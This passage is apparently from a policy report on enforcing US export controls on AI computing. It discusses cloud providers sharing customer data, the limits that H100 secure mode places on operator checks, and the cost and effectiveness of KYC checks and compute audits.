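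A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that these companies share information, as US financial institutions do to detect fraud. The cloud companies could share the name of the customer's ultimate parent company, the number of chips and the rental dates without revealing the customer's code.

Such a system could reveal a Chinese group's total computing use when the group rents from many unlinked data centers and stays below the license threshold at each. BIS would still need a different rule to limit that total.

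Cloud companies might object that sharing customer records would help competitors find their best customers. A neutral organization could hold the records and reveal a match only when the customer's combined computing use reached a certain level. But the organization would have to protect a valuable database, and a provider that refused to join could attract the customers that most wanted to stay out of it.

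### Encryption and privacy

The H100's secure mode can keep an operator from reading a customer's data and code while the chips process them. This protects a hospital's patient records, for example, but it also prevents the operator from checking what the customer is running. The operator can still count the chips and hours used and measure the electricity, so the secure mode hinders checks on what the computing is for much more than checks on how much is used.

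The same technology could also help check what customers use the computing for. Scher and Thiergart propose testing AI models in secure environments that run only software approved by both sides and give neither side access to sensitive data. A cloud company could also use these environments to confirm that a customer was running an agreed program. The customer would need approval for each new version, which might be tolerable for a finished chatbot but very inconvenient for researchers who change their code every day. As with location checks, a well-resourced government might be able to defeat the chips' security.

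### Effectiveness and cost

Avellar and Grunewald rate their four checks on users and uses as follows:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of KYC checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
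| Audits of computing supplied | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The assessment covered money, staff time and the burden on companies, but didn't include a calculated cost for each method. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks need researchers and access to company databases. Audits of computing use should need less new data, since the operator already has logs and bills, but someone has to match those records to the right customers and investigate discrepancies.

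To limit the cost, BIS could require the more thorough checks only above a certain number of chips or chip-hours. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters upload KYC reports to a BIS website, which would compare them with licenses and shipping records. If a company had bought 5,000 chips but had no KYC report on file, an official would receive an alert.

That comparison would work only for buyers, because renters don't appear in shipping records. To check renters, BIS would have to start with the operator's bills, and an auditor would have to compare them with the number of chips in the building and the money in the operator's bank account.
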